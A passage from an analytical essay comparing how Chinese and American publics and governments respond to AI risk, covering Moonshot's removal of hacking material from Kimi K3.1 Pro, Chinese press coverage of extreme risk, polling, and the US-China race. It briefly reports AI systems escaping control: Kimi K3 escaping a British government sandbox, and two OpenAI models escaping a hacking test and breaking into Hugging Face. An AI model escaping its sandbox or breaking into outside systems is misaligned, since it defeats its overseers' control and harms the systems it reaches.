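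Qing Yuan did not cite worry among Chinese citizens or call for slower development. Most of the essay is about diplomacy. It criticises unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and recommends that governments start with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief. The essay appeared three days before Xi met President Trump. The author may well have meant the warning sincerely, but foreign governments were a more obvious audience for it than anxious Chinese readers.

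Chinese officials also worry about other countries' AI. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. A government can fear this kind of attack by a rival regardless of what its citizens think.

### Moonshot's missing hacking lessons

A Chinese company has also limited a model on its own initiative. Moonshot AI removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (October 2026). Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model.

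It is unclear who, if anyone, persuaded the company to do this. In August, British government testers had found that an earlier model, Kimi K3, could escape their sandbox. Moonshot may also have wanted to reassure regulators or foreign customers. There is no sign that Chinese users campaigned for the change, and the average user would hardly notice the missing material.

The restriction may not last, because in November Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can now train the model further and put back some of what the company left out.

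### What Chinese people hear about extreme risk

Chinese people can easily read that AI might escape human control. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), or "Why the world is watching superintelligence", a conversation with the AI researcher Zeng Yi. In September the news site Guancha (观察者网) covered an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist. Its article, *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), said that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring AI systems and that people might be losing control of them. The *Global Times* reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026).

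Most of these stories are about American companies. In July, two OpenAI models escaped during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?", 2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, compared the models to a pupil who leaves an exam to search the teacher's office for the answers. The author blamed light American regulation and insisted that refusing to develop AI was no solution. A reader could finish it more afraid of AI but still see little reason to complain to the Chinese government.

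It is much harder to tell how many Chinese people share these fears, because no Chinese figure comparable to Quinnipiac's 73% seems to have been published. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) describes a mostly optimistic public, including some parents who let their children use AI toys because they trust the government to keep out anything harmful. It also reports that censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes. Chinese people may therefore be unworried about extreme risks, or worried but quiet, and in either case they would put little pressure on officials.

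### Who decides

Distrust may still help American politicians limit risky AI. A governor who wants to restrain frontier models knows that most voters will approve, while a Chinese official has no such encouragement. Americans can also hear from researchers who resign in protest, and laws like SB 53 protect some of those who speak out. If a company reports a serious accident under these laws, a hidden danger could become a public scandal.

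But Chinese officials have raised catastrophic risks anyway, and the American public's approval has not produced strong laws. In 2026, only security agencies and companies stopped anything, usually on the advice of specialists who had seen a model misbehave. This fits a second view, that officials and companies make the decisions in both countries and the public plays no part.

The second view explains the evidence better so far. American distrust has helped create requirements to publish, report and undergo audits, which may matter a great deal later, but it has not visibly kept a dangerous frontier model from the public. The American government has still gone further than China's is known to have, by forcing two leading models off the market because they could help hackers. Elections explain little of this difference, because the order bypassed both Congress and the voters.

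### The race with China

Appeals to a race with China, like those of David Sacks, may be one reason that public worry has so little effect. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that in a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. Concern about Chinese leadership was also rated 6 or more by 72%. A politician who rejects safety rules in the name of competition can therefore also claim to speak for the public.

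Most Americans seem to want both safety and leadership. In September 2026, 30% told Quinnipiac that companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. The 86% who backed safety standards accepted slower development, but Quinnipiac's question did not mention China. Support would probably be lower if it had asked whether people would accept the same standards even if China then took the lead.

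Rivalry can also lead to restrictions. The June order was an export control aimed at foreigners, and officials who cared only about speed would not have disabled two of America's best models. The race argument therefore seems to work better against rules the public wants than against rules security officials want.

The argument would be weaker if both countries accepted limits. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting adds little detail, and neither government has said which models the guardrails would cover.
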